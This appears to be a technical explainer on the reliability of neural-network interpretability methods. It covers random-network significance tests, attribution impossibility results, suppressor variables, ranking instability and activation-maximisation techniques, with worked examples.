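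In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. They found brain activity that seemed related to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many small regions without correcting for some passing by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because many methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. It proposes repeating the whole analysis on B random networks and calculating

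p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

Suppose a heatmap assigns 40% of its total score to a copyright tag. A researcher could compute the same share for 20 random networks. If none reaches 40%, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If two do, p is 3/21, or about 0.14, and the heatmap may reflect only the tag's sharp edges. Unlike Adebayo and colleagues' test, this one concerns a specific finding, so noise in the heatmap doesn't automatically improve the result.

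The paper's experiments concern probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read information from a network's hidden layers. At every layer of BERT, an older language model, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing, but not significantly better than at the same layer in 100 random copies of the network. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. Much of that information was already present in the input and survived the random layers, so a comparison with guessing would have credited it to BERT's training.

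Researchers need to choose the score carefully when they apply the test to heatmaps. For attribution, the paper suggests measuring how well the attribution scores correlate with the effects of changing the features. In a linear network, gradient times input exactly predicts the effect of setting each feature to zero, whether the weights are trained or random. Every random network would then tie with the trained one, and p would be 1 even though the explanation is exact. The test is therefore better suited to checking claims about what training has added, such as reliance on a copyright tag, than to checking the accuracy of an attribution method.

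The paper calls the comparison with random networks a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may pass it. It gives the example of a small network with two internal units, A and B, which both copy the input. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. In one explanation the output depends only on A, in another only on B, and in a third on both. All three predict the output correctly for every input, and the first two are equally simple, so preferring the simplest explanation doesn't decide between them. A researcher has to intervene on the units separately to tell the explanations apart. When the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output, which rules out the explanation with only B, and setting B to 1 rules out the one with only A. In a large network, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions would separate the competing explanations.

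## What an importance score does and does not imply

Suppose a network estimates the probability that a borrower will repay a loan, and Integrated Gradients gives the borrower's income a score of 0.3. This score does not imply that a slightly higher income would raise the estimate further. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, no way of interpreting such scores can guarantee better answers to this kind of question than guessing.

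### The impossibility theorem

The theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, such as f₁(x1) + f₂(x2), each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the Shapley-value approach of Lundberg and Lee, meet both conditions.

If the output depends on a single feature, completeness fixes that feature's score at f(x) − f(x′). With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the score is f(1) − f(0), whatever the function does in between or just beyond 1. A small ReLU network can compute each of the following functions, which continue past 1 with the same slope:

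| Function | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Falls from 1 to 0 at x = 0.5, then rises back to 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays there | 1 | 0 |
| Rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 | 1 | −1 |

Any function with f(0) = f(1) scores 0, whether it is flat or steep at the input. A function can score 1 whether its output has stopped responding to the feature or falls as the feature grows.

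The general proof uses the same freedom. For any behaviour of the output near the input and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that behaves that way near the input, then adjust it further away until its average over the baseline produces that score. They can therefore build two models with identical scores, one whose output rises with the feature and one whose output falls, so a user who sees only the scores cannot tell them apart.

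To state this as a formula, take any rule that reads the scores and answers "rises" or "falls", perhaps with some randomness. Let a be its lowest probability of being right among the models that rise, and b its lowest among those that fall. The theorem is

a + b ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0, so no rule beats these.

The proof assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the range of changes the user asks about. A black image usually satisfies this, and for SHAP a single training example outside the range is enough. The proof also assumes that the class of models contains the bent functions, which are made of a few straight pieces outside that range. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent these functions. Linear models can't, and all these methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly.

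This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the score's sign can be wrong in more than a quarter of cases for very simple curves. One example is f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The slope is 2a − 1 and the score is 0.36a − 1, so their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens about 31% of the time.

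### Tests on trained networks

Attribution scores might still be more reliable for trained networks than for the models constructed in the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tabular data (such as credit applications and the ages of abalone) and three of small images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then tested whether the attribution scores could be used to tell if raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, which matters to someone who wants to reverse a decision. They also tested whether the scores could be used to tell if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, as it would be if a network relied on a watermark in an X-ray.

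SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because both questions concern small changes and these methods depend only on the model's behaviour near the input. On images, every method performed close to chance. The image result is weaker evidence of how well heatmaps work in practice, because the test treated each pixel as a separate feature and people look at whole regions.

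SHAP and Integrated Gradients failed partly because they measure contributions, while the test was about slopes. But users do draw conclusions about slopes from these scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021) took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly by changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature, and a user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output as the feature rises by up to 0.05. If the output differs by 0.01 at some point well inside this range, it must differ at least slightly over a stretch of 0.02, which is 40% of the range. One random query therefore has at least a 40% chance of landing there, and five queries have at least a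 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten watermark pixels, they estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate of 90%. That is practical for a small classifier but takes a lot of computation for a large one, and checking every group of pixels in a photograph this way would be infeasible.

### Why simple functions are easier to explain

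Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the negative result to other kinds of explanation and identify conditions under which it no longer holds. They start with all the functions that a user considers possible and keep those that match the model's prediction at one input. The explanation then rules out some of these functions. They call the explanation informative if the remaining functions can produce fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of other inputs than the full set of matching functions could.

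By this standard, even a correct gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because such a function can bend arbitrarily sharply near the input. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative when the functions are simple enough, meaning functions with limited slope and curvature for the gradient and shallow trees for SHAP.

Suppose the output is 0.5 and the slope is 2. If the second derivative never exceeds 4 in size, the output after an increase of 0.1 must lie between 0.68 and 0.72. Without a limit on the second derivative, the output could take any value. Taimeskhanov and Garreau reach a similar conclusion for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity and give unused features a score of zero. If the function is smooth and the method meets a further stability condition, the curvature limits how far the scores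 can differ from the gradient times the change from the baseline. The methods therefore give nearly the same scores when the function is almost linear.

Users seldom know such a limit for a deep network, and a ReLU network has points where the slope changes abruptly. Günther and colleagues suggest providing information about the model's robustness with the explanation. Their results are for tabular data, and they leave images to future work.

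### A useful feature that carries no class information

Scores can mislead even when the model is linear and its slopes are known exactly. Suppose two classes are equally common and have means (0, 0) and (1, 0). Within each class, both features have variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The second feature, x2, has the same distribution in both classes, so a classifier that uses only x2 is right half the time.

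Yet x2 helps. It shares some of its noise with x1, and the best estimate of the noise in x1 is half of x2. Subtracting this estimate leaves x1 − 0.5·x2, which still separates the class means by 1 but has a variance of 0.75 instead of 1. Accuracy rises from 69.1% with x1 alone to 71.8% with both. The weights of the best linear classifier are the inverse of the covariance matrix times the difference between the class means:

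w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) = (1.33, −0.67)

With these weights and a constant of −0.67, the output is the log-odds of the second class. The input (1, 0) gets a probability of 0.66 for that class, and (1, 1) gets only 0.5, because a high x2 suggests that noise has raised x1.

A feature like x2, which improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature, is a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model can use age to work out whether a reading is unusually high.

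The gradient for the two-feature classifier is (1.33, −0.67) at every input, so x2 appears to be half as important as x1 and to count against the second class. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming et al., 2023) derives the scores of many methods for a problem of this kind. LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the standard backward-pass methods all gave the suppressor a nonzero score. Looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because if x2 varied only a fifth as much, with the same correlation, its weight would be 2.5 times that of x1.

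Conditional Shapley values take correlations into account but still give x2 a nonzero score. At (1, 1), the marginal version gives 0.67 to x1 and −0.67 to x2, while the conditional version gives 0.27 and −0.27. The conditional score for x2 is −0.27 because learning x2 alone doesn't change the expected output, learning it after x1 lowers the expected output by 0.54, and the Shapley value averages the two changes.

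### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Haufe and colleagues argue that this undermines most of the reasons for using attribution. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property: a feature should receive a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. If a method lacks this property, a biologist can't treat a high-scoring gene as a candidate cause of a disease. An auditor who sees a high score for a protected attribute, such as sex, can't tell whether the model exploits the attribute or uses it to remove its influence from another feature. Faithfulness tests don't detect the problem, because removing the suppressor reduces accuracy, here from 71.8% to 69.1%.

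The obvious reply is that attribution explains the model, not the world. The classifier does use x2, and a method that gave x2 zero importance would hide this. If a new measuring device removed the correlation between the two features, the classifier's accuracy would fall to 67.3%, below that of x1 alone, and only someone who knew about the dependence on x2 would see the risk. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) already distinguished importance as influence on a model's decision from importance as a statistical relation to the target.

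Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values should depend on the purpose of the explanation. For a model of loan defaults, they changed each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average value and measured how much the predicted risk fell. It fell far more when the features were chosen by marginal Shapley values, because these give credit only to features that the model uses. In another test, they simulated drug responses that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes, because they also give credit to correlated genes that the model left out.

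The reply justifies the scores but not the conclusions that people draw from them. Haufe and colleagues accept that most methods aim to find the features that a model uses. They object that doctors, scientists and regulators usually also want to know something about the data, which they can't learn from the model's function alone. The same weights of 1.33 and −0.67 would mean something quite different if the two features were independent, because each feature would then carry its own evidence about the class.

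### PatternLocal

One remedy is to combine the model with its training data. For linear models, a method called Pattern replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the two-feature example, the covariance is 1.33 for x1 and 1.33 × 0.5 − 0.67 × 1 = 0 for x2.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend this to neural networks with PatternLocal. The program first fits a linear formula with weights w around the input, as LIME does. It then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those near the input, and calculates the formula's output ỹ = w · x for each. The score of feature j is

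aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where λ is a small constant that stabilises the result. Using ỹ instead of the true label keeps the explanation tied to the model.

They illustrate the method with two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor d, which form the three features s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d. The label depends only on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, the gradient of the ideal decision function is (2, 1, −1), which gives the distractor as much weight, in absolute value, as the second feature. But the distractor's covariance with ỹ is (2 − 1 − 1) times the variance of d, which is zero.

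That calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set, and concentrating on nearby examples changes them. In a very small neighbourhood the features are almost uncorrelated, so the scores move back towards the original weights. Within one class of the two-feature example, a Gaussian weighting with a standard deviation of 1 gives x2 a score of −0.25 times that of x1, halfway between the weights' ratio of −0.5 and the desired zero. A wider neighbourhood cancels the noise better but describes the network less locally.

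Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which simple block shapes determined the class and smoothed background noise created suppressor pixels. On the nonlinear tasks, PatternLocal placed importance closer to the true shapes than the other attribution methods did. When the shapes could move and rotate in correlated noise, however, it was no better than two edge detectors, and sometimes worse. The shapes had sharp outlines, which suit edge detectors. In examples from brain scans with artificial lesions that lacked such outlines, the edge detectors failed and PatternLocal matched the lesions better than LIME did.

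They tuned every method's settings using the known correct answers, which a user with real data wouldn't have. PatternLocal also needs enough training examples near the input and images that line up with one another, as medical scans often do but ordinary photographs don't. A high PatternLocal score also doesn't show that the model uses a feature. In the earlier example, the model ignores the lighter, but the lighter would get a high score because it is correlated with the output. A user who wants to know both what the model uses and what is related to its answer needs two sets of scores.

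### Ranking correlated features

Correlation also makes rankings unreliable when a model is retrained. If smoking and carrying a lighter always went together, a model that used only smoking and one that used only the lighter would predict equally well, but they would rank the two features in opposite orders. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings by overall importance, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP scores. Three properties can't all hold when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated:

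- **Faithful:** if one feature scores higher than another in a model, it ranks higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

The proof is short. Suppose feature A scores higher than feature B in one model and lower in another. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say A. Stability requires the same order for both models, but faithfulness requires B to come first for the second. Caraker and colleagues proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

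The theorem assumes that such a pair of models exists, and correlation alone doesn't ensure this. In a standard set of breast-tumour measurements, two measures of size had a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance differed in 48% of pairs of retrained tree-based models. Another two features had a correlation of 0.82 but changed order only 2% of the time, because one was clearly more important. The order was less stable in neural networks, where 87% of feature pairs changed order more than 10% of the time, compared with 37% in the tree-based models. Random error in KernelSHAP explained little of this, since only 11% of pairs changed order that often when the calculation was repeated on one fixed network.

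Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many retrained models and reporting a tie where the difference isn't clear. This can take many models. For the two measures of tumour size, averages over ten models still disagreed about the order 45% of the time, and averages over 25 models 30% of the time. Such an average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so explaining a particular model's decision still requires that model's own scores.

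### Reading a positive, zero or negative score

What a user may conclude depends on the method. The table compares the gradient with Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values.

| Score | Gradient | Integrated Gradients or marginal Shapley value | What doesn't follow from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | A small enough increase in the feature raises the output | The feature's share of the change from the baseline is positive | That a larger increase would raise the output, or that the feature is associated with the class |
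| Zero | The output is level at this point | The feature's effects are absent or cancel out | That the model ignores the feature |
| Negative | A small enough increase lowers the output | The feature's share of the change from the baseline is negative | That removing the feature would improve the prediction, or that it is evidence against the class |

A nonzero score establishes that the model's output depends on the feature somewhere, whether at the input, along the path from the baseline or among the combinations that the method tried. The exceptions are conditional Shapley values and PatternLocal, which can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model doesn't use, as in the lighter example. A zero score doesn't establish that the output is independent of the feature for any method in the table. For the gradient, saturation is enough to produce a zero score for a feature that the output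 depends on.

Negative scores are especially easy to misread. The two-feature classifier gives x2 a weight of −0.67, but high values of x2 are no more common in one class than in the other. The negative sign means that, for a given value of x1, a higher x2 makes the second class less likely. A user has to examine the data to claim more than that about the classes, and has to change the feature and rerun the model to claim more about the model.

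## How activation maximisation finds the pattern for a class

Activation maximisation constructs an input for a class or a unit, whereas attribution needs an existing input to explain. The search takes only a few lines of code. Most research has focused on making the results recognisable, and the methods chosen for this also change what the results mean.

### The search

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method. The trained weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the input x:

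1. Start from an image of random pixels.
2. Compute the gradient of the chosen unit's activation h with respect to the pixels.
3. Take a small step in that direction: x ← x + η∇h(x), where η sets the size of the step.
4. Rescale the image to the average length of the images in the data set, treating each image as a list of numbers. Return to step 2 until the activation hardly rises any more.

Without step 4, the search could increase a linear unit's activation without limit by scaling up the image. With it, the best image is proportional to the unit's weights, so for a first layer the method reproduces the filter pictures that researchers could already draw. In deeper layers, the search may stop at a pattern that is better only than similar patterns. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran the search from nine random starts for each unit, on small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches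 of photographs. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to the classes of an ImageNet network. They replaced the fixed length with a penalty and maximised S(x) − λ‖x‖², where S is the logit of the class and λ is the strength of the penalty. They started from an image of zeros, which represented the average training photograph because they had subtracted that average from the network's inputs.

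The target can be any number that has a gradient. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) maximised a feature that a second network had extracted from an image classifier's activations. Circles emerged from the noise, followed by the texture of a golf ball. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) extended an image classifier with a layer that predicts activity in the human visual cortex. The images generated for face-selective areas contained eyes and mouths. Two people in a scanner then viewed images made for five brain regions. In each person, four of the five regions responded most strongly to the images made for them, although the difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in only one for the other.

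### Logit or probability

Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit because a search for a high probability can succeed by lowering the rival classes. The gradient of the log-probability shows how much of the effort goes there:

∇log p_c = (1 − p_c)∇z_c − Σ_{j≠c} p_j∇z_j

Here z_c and p_c are the logit and probability of the chosen class. The probabilities of the other classes add up to 1 − p_c, so the search always gives as much weight to lowering their logits as to raising z_c. For example, if the chosen class is cat and the image currently looks like a dog, removing dog features helps about as much as adding cat features.

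Logits may be preferable simply because they are easier to optimise. Both terms shrink towards zero as p_c approaches 1, so the search slows down as the network becomes confident. *Feature Visualization* reports that logits give better-looking images, but suggests that this could be because optimising through softmax is difficult.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) also maximises logits, but a high logit doesn't guarantee a high probability. An image optimised for a high cat logit can have an even higher dog logit, in which case the network classifies it as a dog.

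### Why an unconstrained search returns noise

In a deep classifier, the search usually produces fine-grained noise that the network scores very highly, partly because the input is so large. If the slopes for the 150,528 numbers in a photograph have an average size of 0.01, changing every number by 0.01 in the right direction raises the logit by about 15. The changes are tiny, and neighbouring pixels may need to move in opposite directions, so together they look like noise. Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, rely on the same sensitivity.

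The network's layers also create patterns in the gradient. *Feature Visualization* attributes these to pooling and to convolutions that move the filter by more than one pixel at a time. Suppose a filter with weights (1, 1, 1) moves along a row two pixels at a time, and the network adds up the outputs. Every second pixel falls under two filter positions and the others under only one, so the gradient along the row is 1, 2, 1, 2. Gradient ascent then produces stripes in the image, even though the filter weights all three of its pixels equally.

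### Penalties and random shifts

Image priors are penalties, constraints or generative models that keep the search close to realistic images. The simplest is the size penalty of Simonyan and colleagues, which removes extreme pixel values and anything that doesn't raise the score.

In the capped-sum network, every sum of at least 1 gives the maximum output. Without a penalty, a search that starts at (0.3, 0.1) climbs to about (0.6, 0.4) and stops, and one that starts at (0.8, 0.4) never moves, because the gradient there is zero. If λ(x1² + x2²) is subtracted from the output, the only solution for any positive λ up to 1 is (0.5, 0.5), which has the smallest sum of squares among the inputs that reach the maximum. A larger λ lowers the network's output at the solution. At λ = 2, the solution is (0.25, 0.25), where the output is only 0.5.

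However, the size penalty doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged, so it can be the same for noise and for a picture. For example, the rows 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 have the same size. Total variation instead penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. If we square the differences and add them up, the penalty is 3 for the first row and 1 for the second. But it is only 1/3 for a gradual ramp, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, so this penalty also discourages the sharp edges that real objects have. Blurring the image after every step has the same drawback. Bilateral filters, which smooth an image while preserving its edges, reduce the problem.

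Random shifts remove patterns that produce a high output only in one exact position. Before each step, the program moves, rotates or rescales the image slightly, so the search has to find a pattern that produces a high output on average. A unit with weights (−1, 1, −1, 1) returns 2 for the stripes. If the stripes continue beyond the row and move by one pixel, it returns −2, so the average gain is zero. A unit with weights (−1, −1, 1, 1) returns 2 for the edge, and still returns 1 if the edge moves by a pixel in either direction. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to five degrees.

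### Searching over waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that vary slowly to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. The Fourier transform calculates the strength and position of each wave. In photographs, the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones. *Feature Visualization* therefore searches by adjusting waves instead of pixels, on a scale that gives every frequency equal energy in natural images.

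For example, suppose an image has two pixels and the gradient with respect to them is (1, −0.8). A gradient step on the pixels then mostly increases the contrast between them. If we instead describe the image by a brightness u and a contrast v, with pixels u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, the gradient is 0.2 for u and 0.18 for v. A gradient step on u and v with step size 1 changes the pixels by 0.218 and 0.182, so they brighten together and the contrast hardly grows.

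This changes the path the search takes, but not which images have the highest score. Fine patterns can still build up if the gradient keeps adding them, as they do in deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that images made this way for a vision transformer had much more energy in the fine waves than photographs have, but they did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

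The MACO method fixes the strength of every wave at its average over ImageNet and lets the search adjust only the phases, which set where each wave has its peaks. Each wave is written r·exp(iφ), with r fixed and φ free. An edge appears where the peaks and troughs of many waves line up, so adjusting the phases alone can still produce recognisable objects. Psychological experiments support this choice, having found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. The constraint rules out an excess of fine waves, and the only random transformations still needed are crops and added noise.

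Fel and colleagues tested the images they made for a ResNet on other classifiers. VGG16 recognised 90% of the MACO images but only 20% of those from the 2017 method. Realism also conflicted with activation on another network, where leaving out the random crops and noise raised the average logit from about 5 to 11.7 but made the images less like real photographs. They warn that a network may rely on a pattern with an unnatural mixture of waves, which a realistic image would not show.

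### Generator networks and diffusion models

A more powerful way to rule out noise is to let the search choose only among images that a second network can draw. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G, which turns a list of numbers called a code into an image. The search adjusts the code y:

maximise h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

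The gradient passes back from the unit h through the image to the code. The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the features of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each number in the code within the range that real photographs typically produce, which improved the images considerably. Codes from convolutional layers gave repeated fragments of objects, while those from a later, fully connected layer gave whole objects. This is probably because each number in that layer's code depends on the entire image.

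The results looked almost real, but the quality fell when the network under study had a different design from CaffeNet. How strongly an image activated a unit also did not correlate with how recognisable the image was. A more basic problem is that it is hard to tell which parts of the image come from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the image for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the network responds to grass. But a generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns might add the grass even if the network did not respond to it.

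The generator is now usually a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise in many steps. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) searches for a text prompt that makes the diffusion model Stable Diffusion draw images that the classifier assigns to the target class. The language model BERT writes the prompt by filling the gaps in a fixed sentence, and the search adjusts an extra input to BERT that steers its choice of words. A user can then read the prompt as well as look at the images.

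The test covered 30 ImageNet classes with 100 images each. For 15 of these classes, human annotators had found that the classifier used spurious features, such as the background. The table gives the average number of images that activated the right class.

| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with genuine features | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| The class name | 43.06 | 86.40 | 64.73 |
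| A description by ChatGPT | 41.20 | 78.53 | 59.87 |
| DiffExplainer, an earlier search for prompts | 33.20 | 47.66 | 39.83 |
| DEXTER | 63.00 | 87.86 | 75.43 |

Almost all of DEXTER's advantage over the class name comes from the spurious classes. That makes sense, because a picture of the named object isn't enough if the classifier also relies on a certain background. But the scores varied widely between classes, with a standard deviation of 31 for DEXTER in the spurious group. The search takes about ten minutes per class and depends on an additional training signal that rewards words that have worked well so far. Without this signal, the average score fell to 11.83.

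### Matching real images instead of maximising

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximisation with a search for an image whose activations have the same distribution as those of real photographs of the class. For each feature map in a few chosen layers, the program sorts the values from the generated image, sorts those from the photographs, and penalises the squared differences between the two lists.

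Suppose a feature map responds to eyes and has four positions. In a typical photograph its sorted values are 0, 0, 1 and 3. An image covered with eyes might give 0, 3, 3 and 3. The average squared difference is (0 + 9 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 3.25, which the search reduces by removing the surplus eyes. In a method that maximises activation, those eyes would raise the score, which is why older feature visualisations often repeat one motif across the picture. Sorting discards the positions of the values, so it doesn't control how the parts fit together. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that complex spatial arrangements remain difficult.

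For a hidden unit, the method takes the photographs that activate the unit most and multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit, calculated with LRP. Without this weighting, a unit that detects ears might get an image full of grass because the animals in its photographs stand on grass.

Each image was tested on the network under study and on CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to see whether both assigned it to the intended class. DeepInversion, an older method, maximises the class score and uses feature statistics.

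| Method | ResNet-50, same network | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-L/16, same network | ViT-L/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier (2017) | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 64.8% |

The first two rows show the weakness of logits in practice. The network used to optimise the images assigned most of them to a class other than the intended one. MACO's low scores are hard to reconcile with Fel and colleagues' finding that other classifiers recognised most of its images. The two teams used different networks and image sizes, so MACO's results may depend heavily on its settings.

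VITAL's success depends on having photographs of the class. It also copies whatever the network's features detect in those photographs, whether or not this affects the class score, which is a fault if the image is meant to show only what affects the score.

### What separates classes and what is typical of one

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, showed how the score and the image prior fit together. By Bayes' rule,

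log p(x | class) = log p(class | x) + log p(x) − log p(class)

The last term is the same for every image, so if the classifier supplies the first term on the right and the prior supplies the second, the search finds the most probable image of the class. A search without a prior treats all images as equally probable, which is why it can produce noise. A size penalty of λ‖x‖² is equivalent to assuming that each pixel is independently and normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1/(2λ). Images drawn from that distribution look like television static, so it describes photographs poorly.

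The two-feature classifier from the last section shows how much the prior matters. Its classes have means (0, 0) and (1, 0), each feature has variance 1, and the correlation is 0.5. The output is the log-odds of the second class, with weights w = (1.33, −0.67). With a size penalty, the input that maximises the penalised output is w/(2λ), which is proportional to the weights and equals them at λ = 0.5.

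Now replace the penalty with a Gaussian prior centred on the first class and with the data's covariance matrix Σ. The search maximises

w · x − ½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x

and the solution is

x = Σw = (1.33 − 0.5 × 0.67, 0.5 × 1.33 − 0.67) = (1, 0),

the mean of the second class. This is no coincidence. The log-odds compare the probability of x in the second class with its probability in the first. Adding the log-probability in the first class cancels the comparison and leaves the log-probability in the second, which peaks at that class's mean. If the search used the log-probability of the class instead of the log-odds, the matching prior would be the distribution of both classes together.

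The input (1.33, −0.67) shows what separates the classes. Its negative x2 shows that the classifier subtracts x2, a suppressor variable, to cancel noise in x1. The classifier gives this input a probability of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for (1, 0). The input (1, 0) is typical of the second class, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses x2.

An accurate prior can also mislead in the opposite direction, by adding features that the classifier ignores. For a classifier with weights (1, 0), which ignores x2, the search with the same Gaussian prior returns Σw = (1, 0.5). The second entry is nonzero only because a high x1 usually comes with a high x2 in the data. Similarly, a good image prior can put grass under a lawn mower even if the network's output doesn't depend on grass.

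The example also suggests another reason for the noise. If x1 and x2 were neighbouring pixels, the difference between the class means would be equal parts brightness and contrast. The weights contain three times as much contrast as brightness, because contrast varies less in the data and is therefore a more reliable signal. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are much more strongly correlated than these two features, so even an ideal linear classifier would emphasise fine contrasts. Searching over rescaled waves partly reverses this. In coordinates that remove all correlation from the data, a gradient step moves the input in the direction Σw, here (1, 0), instead of w.

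A weak prior is therefore better for finding out what a classifier responds to, including patterns that look unnatural, while a strong prior is better for showing what the class looks like. VITAL and the methods based on generators use fairly strong priors, so an object in one of their images is only weak evidence that the network uses it.

### Sampling instead of maximising

Even with a perfect prior, the single most probable image can be unlike any real one. Suppose 150,528 pixel values independently follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The most probable image is a uniform grey, with every value at 0. Yet almost every image drawn from this distribution is far from that grey image, at a distance of about 388 (the square root of the number of values).

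Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this objection to activation maximisation. They propose drawing many images from the distribution

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z

where p(x) is the distribution of natural images, s(x) is the score of the class or unit, β sets how strongly the score counts, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Among all distributions with the same average score, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

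In the two-feature example, let p be the distribution of the first class and s the classifier's output. At β = 1, q is a Gaussian centred on (1, 0) with covariance Σ, which is the distribution of the second class. Sampling therefore recovers the whole class, whereas maximisation found only its mean. At β = 2, the centre moves to (2, 0) and the samples exaggerate the class. For the classifier that ignores x2, the samples are centred on (1, 0.5), but about 31% of them have a negative x2. This variation gives a user a hint that the classifier doesn't use x2, which a single image couldn't give.

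Earlier researchers had looked for variety in other ways. *Feature Visualization* describes making several images at once and rewarding them for being different, and Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) searched for batches of strongly activating but distinct images to discover which changes a unit ignores. One unit in *Feature Visualization* seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads until the varied images showed that it responded mostly to the texture of fur. However, the pressure to be different can also add unrelated details, such as eyes. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues instead turned the search into approximate sampling by adding random noise at every step:

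x ← x + ε₁∇log p(x) + ε₂∇log p(class | x) + noise

The first gradient moves the image towards realistic images in general, and the second towards the class. The noise keeps the search from settling on one image. Their earlier generator method had no noise term, and for the cardoon, a thistle-like plant, it kept returning a close-up of one plant against a green background.

Zhou and colleagues sample with a diffusion model. At each step, the model predicts the finished image. The program computes the gradient of the score for that prediction and nudges the unfinished image in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this procedure targets q, with the diffusion model approximating the distribution of natural images. Unlike DEXTER, the procedure doesn't use prompts, which they consider a bottleneck because many features inside a network are hard to put into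 words.

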